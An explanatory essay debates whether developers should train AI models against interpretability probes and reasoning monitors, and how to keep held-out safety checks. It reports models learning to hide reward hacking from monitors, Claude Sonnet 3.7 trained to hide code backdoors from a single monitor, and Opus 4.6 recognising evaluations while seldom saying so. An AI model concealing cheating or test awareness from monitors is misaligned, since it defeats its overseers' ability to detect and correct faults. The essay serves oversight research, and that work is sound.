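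The UK AI Security Institute found something similar in Opus 4.6. The model mentioned that it was being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either of the other two models. A developer who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that it was less aware of tests.

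These results make internals more valuable as a check, but they don't show that developers should never train on any internal signal. Nanda replied to Schoen that interpretability isn't a single technique. If linear probes break, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work after training against another. This is true, but detectors that look different sometimes fail together, and nobody can yet reliably predict when.

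In August 2026, after Goodfire announced its replication of the hallucination study, one researcher argued that developers should train on probes before they train on written reasoning. Developers can fit new probes to other data or other layers, but if a model moves its bad reasoning out of the text altogether, no monitor of the text will catch it. People can also read written reasoning directly, but not activations. These are good reasons to protect written reasoning, but training against a probe changes the text as well. In Aether's experiment, it made all the language-model judges worse at spotting cheats, so training against a probe may also make the text less useful for monitoring.

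### If every training signal is a proxy

Nanda mainly argues that banning internals from training holds them to a standard that nothing else in training meets. All alignment training optimises some measurable stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for answers, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently before anyone has measured the effects. Internals might also capture things that answers can't, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it knew someone was watching. A developer might want to reward that.

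Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts the first half of this argument, since good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour in the high-stakes situations that matter. But he insists that developers never train on at least one measure, and preferably several, or on "anything remotely similar to it either". He would first choose to hold back written reasoning, whereas Amodei would hold back interpretability. The proxy argument is therefore a good answer to a ban on training on internals as such, but it doesn't answer the case for a test set, because a developer can accept that every signal is a proxy and still need one that training hasn't used.

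Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as that test. In February 2026, Nanda trusted no existing lie detector and regarded the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards as experimental, with no important decision depending on it. The value of keeping a tool out of training depends heavily on how well it separates fixed models from unfixed ones. Suppose ordinary training fixes 60% of models, and a fixed model is 9 times as likely as an unfixed one to pass a held-out tool. A model that passes is then 93% likely to be fixed. A developer who also trained on the tool would lose that check and would have to fix 93% of models to do equally well. If a fixed model is only 1.2 times as likely to pass, about what the natural language autoencoder achieved against a hidden motive, the figure drops to 64%.

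Developers therefore lose little by giving up a weak test. But a tool that can barely distinguish faulty models from sound ones may not help much in training either. Keeping the tool out of training also has an advantage that the calculation leaves out, since a developer who sees a model fail the check knows to try again.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explores the idea that training against enough strong and varied detectors at once may make good behaviour easier to learn than any behaviour that fools them all. Anthropic found some support for this when it trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often against a monitor that read only the code, or against one that also read the reasoning. It could not do so against both together without alerting the monitor that read its reasoning.

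A commenter objected that a developer would need a held-out measure to find out whether this plan had worked. The reply was that parents don't usually hold back lessons about good behaviour in some situations so that they can test their children there later. The analogy has some force, because a model might never learn to reason well in situations that developers keep out of training. But parents also see their children in thousands of unplanned situations, which gives them the independent evidence the developer would give up.

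Nanda thinks the purpose of the training matters too. Using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's language and culture, probably does little harm to safety checks. Training against reward hacking this way is riskier, because it might make deception harder to detect in general.

### Two conditional defences

In a discussion in early 2026, McGrath, whose company builds these methods, set three conditions for endorsing their use in a frontier training run. Someone would first have to find a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. The method would also have to work, and there would have to be good theoretical reasons to expect it to keep working. McGrath has proposed one possible solution to the first problem, which is to use some tools for training and others for testing.

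A critic in that discussion doubted that a company with investors to satisfy could judge this impartially. McGrath answered that the leading AI companies would be poor customers, since there are very few of them and they could easily build the methods themselves. But McGrath wouldn't promise never to sell to them, because a method that met the bar would be useless unless developers used it when it mattered. Both positions are reasonable, so it would be better for someone other than the seller to decide whether a method has met the bar.

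Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way brains do, accepts Yudkowsky's argument for language models but thinks it might not apply to a different design. With compassion, for example, merely believing that a distant friend is suffering makes people feel bad, so the brain's reward system must somehow read the brain's own beliefs. That is a kind of training on interpretability, yet it doesn't usually stop people from knowing how their friends are. Byrnes attributes this to the brain updating beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while rewards change desires, so a reward that depends on a belief doesn't directly change the belief.

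Byrnes soon added that if such a system happens to deceive without triggering the detector, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Using a frozen copy leaves language models with much the same problem, because training can still strengthen any text that the probe misclassifies. Byrnes presents his idea as a research direction and thinks it may not work at all.

### Who has to prove what

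Schoen also commented on the burden of proof, arguing that developers assume a training method is harmless until somebody shows that it causes obfuscation. Schoen expected companies to use a method that appeared to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector, even if nobody had a held-out detector they trusted.

The main evidence for this comes from written reasoning. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on reasoning that another copy wrote after it was told the relevant safety rules. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training didn't have the same extreme repetition of odd words, such as "disclaim" and "illusions", as later versions. The commenter conceded that this doesn't prove the fine-tuning caused the repetition. But OpenAI had used the method despite obvious damage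 to the reasoning, and nobody had published a measurement of its effect on monitoring.

Nanda thinks outsiders can supply the missing evidence, and offered to have a junior researcher test a suspect method. Critics would have to show not only obfuscation, but also that the method fails at its own purpose and merely breaks the test, or that it breaks a tool developers need. The second point was easy to argue for written reasoning, which anyone can read. For internals, Nanda thought that only probes for misuse had so far proved important.

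This would be hard for outsiders, because the experiments in earlier sections gave different results depending on the detector, the reward and the length of training, and most used small models. An outside researcher can't repeat a frontier company's training run, so only the company can find out what happened to its tools. But Nanda thought there was time to do the research, because adding the use of model internals to a frontier company's training systems would be "a massive pain". A commenter asked why developers couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to avoid it unless the gains were significant. The reply was that the work would take at most a few days.

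The two sides also need different amounts of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a check passes no more than 5% of faulty models, a developer has to catch 59 out of 59 faulty models. A critic can show damage with far fewer models. If a tool used to miss 5% of faulty models and then misses three out of five after a new kind of training, the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 900. If nobody runs either test, the side with the burden of proof loses.

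It seems fairest for the burden of proof to depend on what a developer claims. If they argue that a model is safe because a tool finds no fault, they should show that the tool can still detect the fault after being used in training. If they train on a probe but check the result by counting cases of cheating directly, they have less to prove, though they may have damaged a tool they will want for faults that are harder to count.

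Developers could also require more evidence where the risk is greater. Kaufmann and colleagues sort rewards for written reasoning into those that conflict with the reward for the final answer, those that support it and those that are unrelated to it. They found that conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. If the same holds for activations, which their experiments didn't test, penalizing cheating that earns the model reward needs much more evidence than rewarding the model for correcting false claims.

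### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic used interpretability on Claude Opus 4.6 both during and after training. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They chose features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and monitored them on a fraction of the training transcripts. Claude then screened the flagged transcripts for notable or concerning cases.

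They also looked for features that became more or less active between stages of training. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in training that rewarded honesty, and the researchers saw no particularly worrying changes. The same method had found a large rise in test awareness in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it can find worrying changes. The researchers had checked that the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of other versions about equally well. That check is sensible, but it doesn't show that the deception features would still detect deception. Testing that would require examples of known deception from the later versions.

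One investigation shows why it helps to use several tools. A faulty calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported that the calculator had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model might be lying on purpose. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, then showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator and was drawing on that earlier result. But an activation oracle indicated that the model represented its answer as deceptive after giving it. A developer who had looked only at the deception features might have trained against a motive that the model didn't have.

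The researchers also suppressed directions associated with test awareness to see whether that awareness affected behaviour. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. Blackmail and sabotage stayed near zero in separate tests. Anthropic gives two possible explanations: the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic again looked for unspoken test awareness in the later Claude Mythos Preview and studied the effect of suppressing it.

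Anthropic describes the features as a way to monitor and investigate the model. Its description ends with Claude sorting the flagged transcripts and doesn't cover whether anyone changed the training because of the findings. If anyone did, that would be the slow leak that Amodei warned about. It would differ from putting the features in the reward, which Anthropic doesn't mention doing.

Anthropic is more exact about written reasoning, which it tried to keep from directly affecting rewards. A technical error let the reasoning do so in less than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and all involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. Anthropic also discloses that Opus 4.6 began with training on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and that some of those models' training could in principle have penalised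 unwanted content in their reasoning. Habits that a model learned from such penalties might therefore pass to later models.

A similar statement about interpretability would help readers judge a clean result. It would list any probes or features used in the reward or the loss, the share of episodes affected, and how many times a reading led developers to change the run. Outside reviewers have begun to examine such disclosures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's reporting with OpenAI's and Google's, and assesses how transparent and verifiable it is.

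### Assessors inside OpenAI

In February 2026, Nanda of Google DeepMind described training on internals as a speculative, longer-term research bet and didn't expect it in frontier training soon. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups embedded to assess its models, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

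An embedded assessor could keep a detector out of training more securely than a developer can, because the people running the training need never see it. Goodfire is an interesting choice for this role because it also sells a platform for training models with interpretability tools. Its appointment doesn't mean that OpenAI trains on those tools. But if a developer did train on an assessor's methods, including published ones, the assessor's later readings would be less independent, even if everyone was honest. For a reading that finds no problem to count as outside evidence, the assessor would need to know which tools had been used to train the model and be free to publish the list.
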